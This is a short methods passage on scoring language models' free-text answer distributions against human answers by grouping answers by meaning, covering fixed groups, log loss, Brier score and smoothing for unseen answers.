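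Grouping free-text answers by meaning turns them into labels. The evaluator pools the human answers with samples from each model, sorts together answers that mean the same thing, and scores each model's distribution over the groups against the human distribution. Semantic entropy, which Merdjanovska and colleagues mention as a successful method for question answering, uses such groups to measure a model's uncertainty.

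The groups must be the same for every model, because broader groups make log loss lower. A single group containing every answer would give every model a loss of zero. Whether "annoyed" and "furious" belong in the same group depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If another model sorts the answers, people should check a sample of its decisions.

Grouping answers can still leave some groups with an estimated probability of zero. When Sorensen and colleagues gave models tasks with many valid answers, 100 replies from the instruction-tuned Gemma contained only about six different valid answers on average. People will often give answers missing from such a sample, and smoothing requires choosing how much probability to reserve for them. The Brier score remains finite when an estimate is zero, but it still requires a fixed set of groups and enough samples to estimate their shares.
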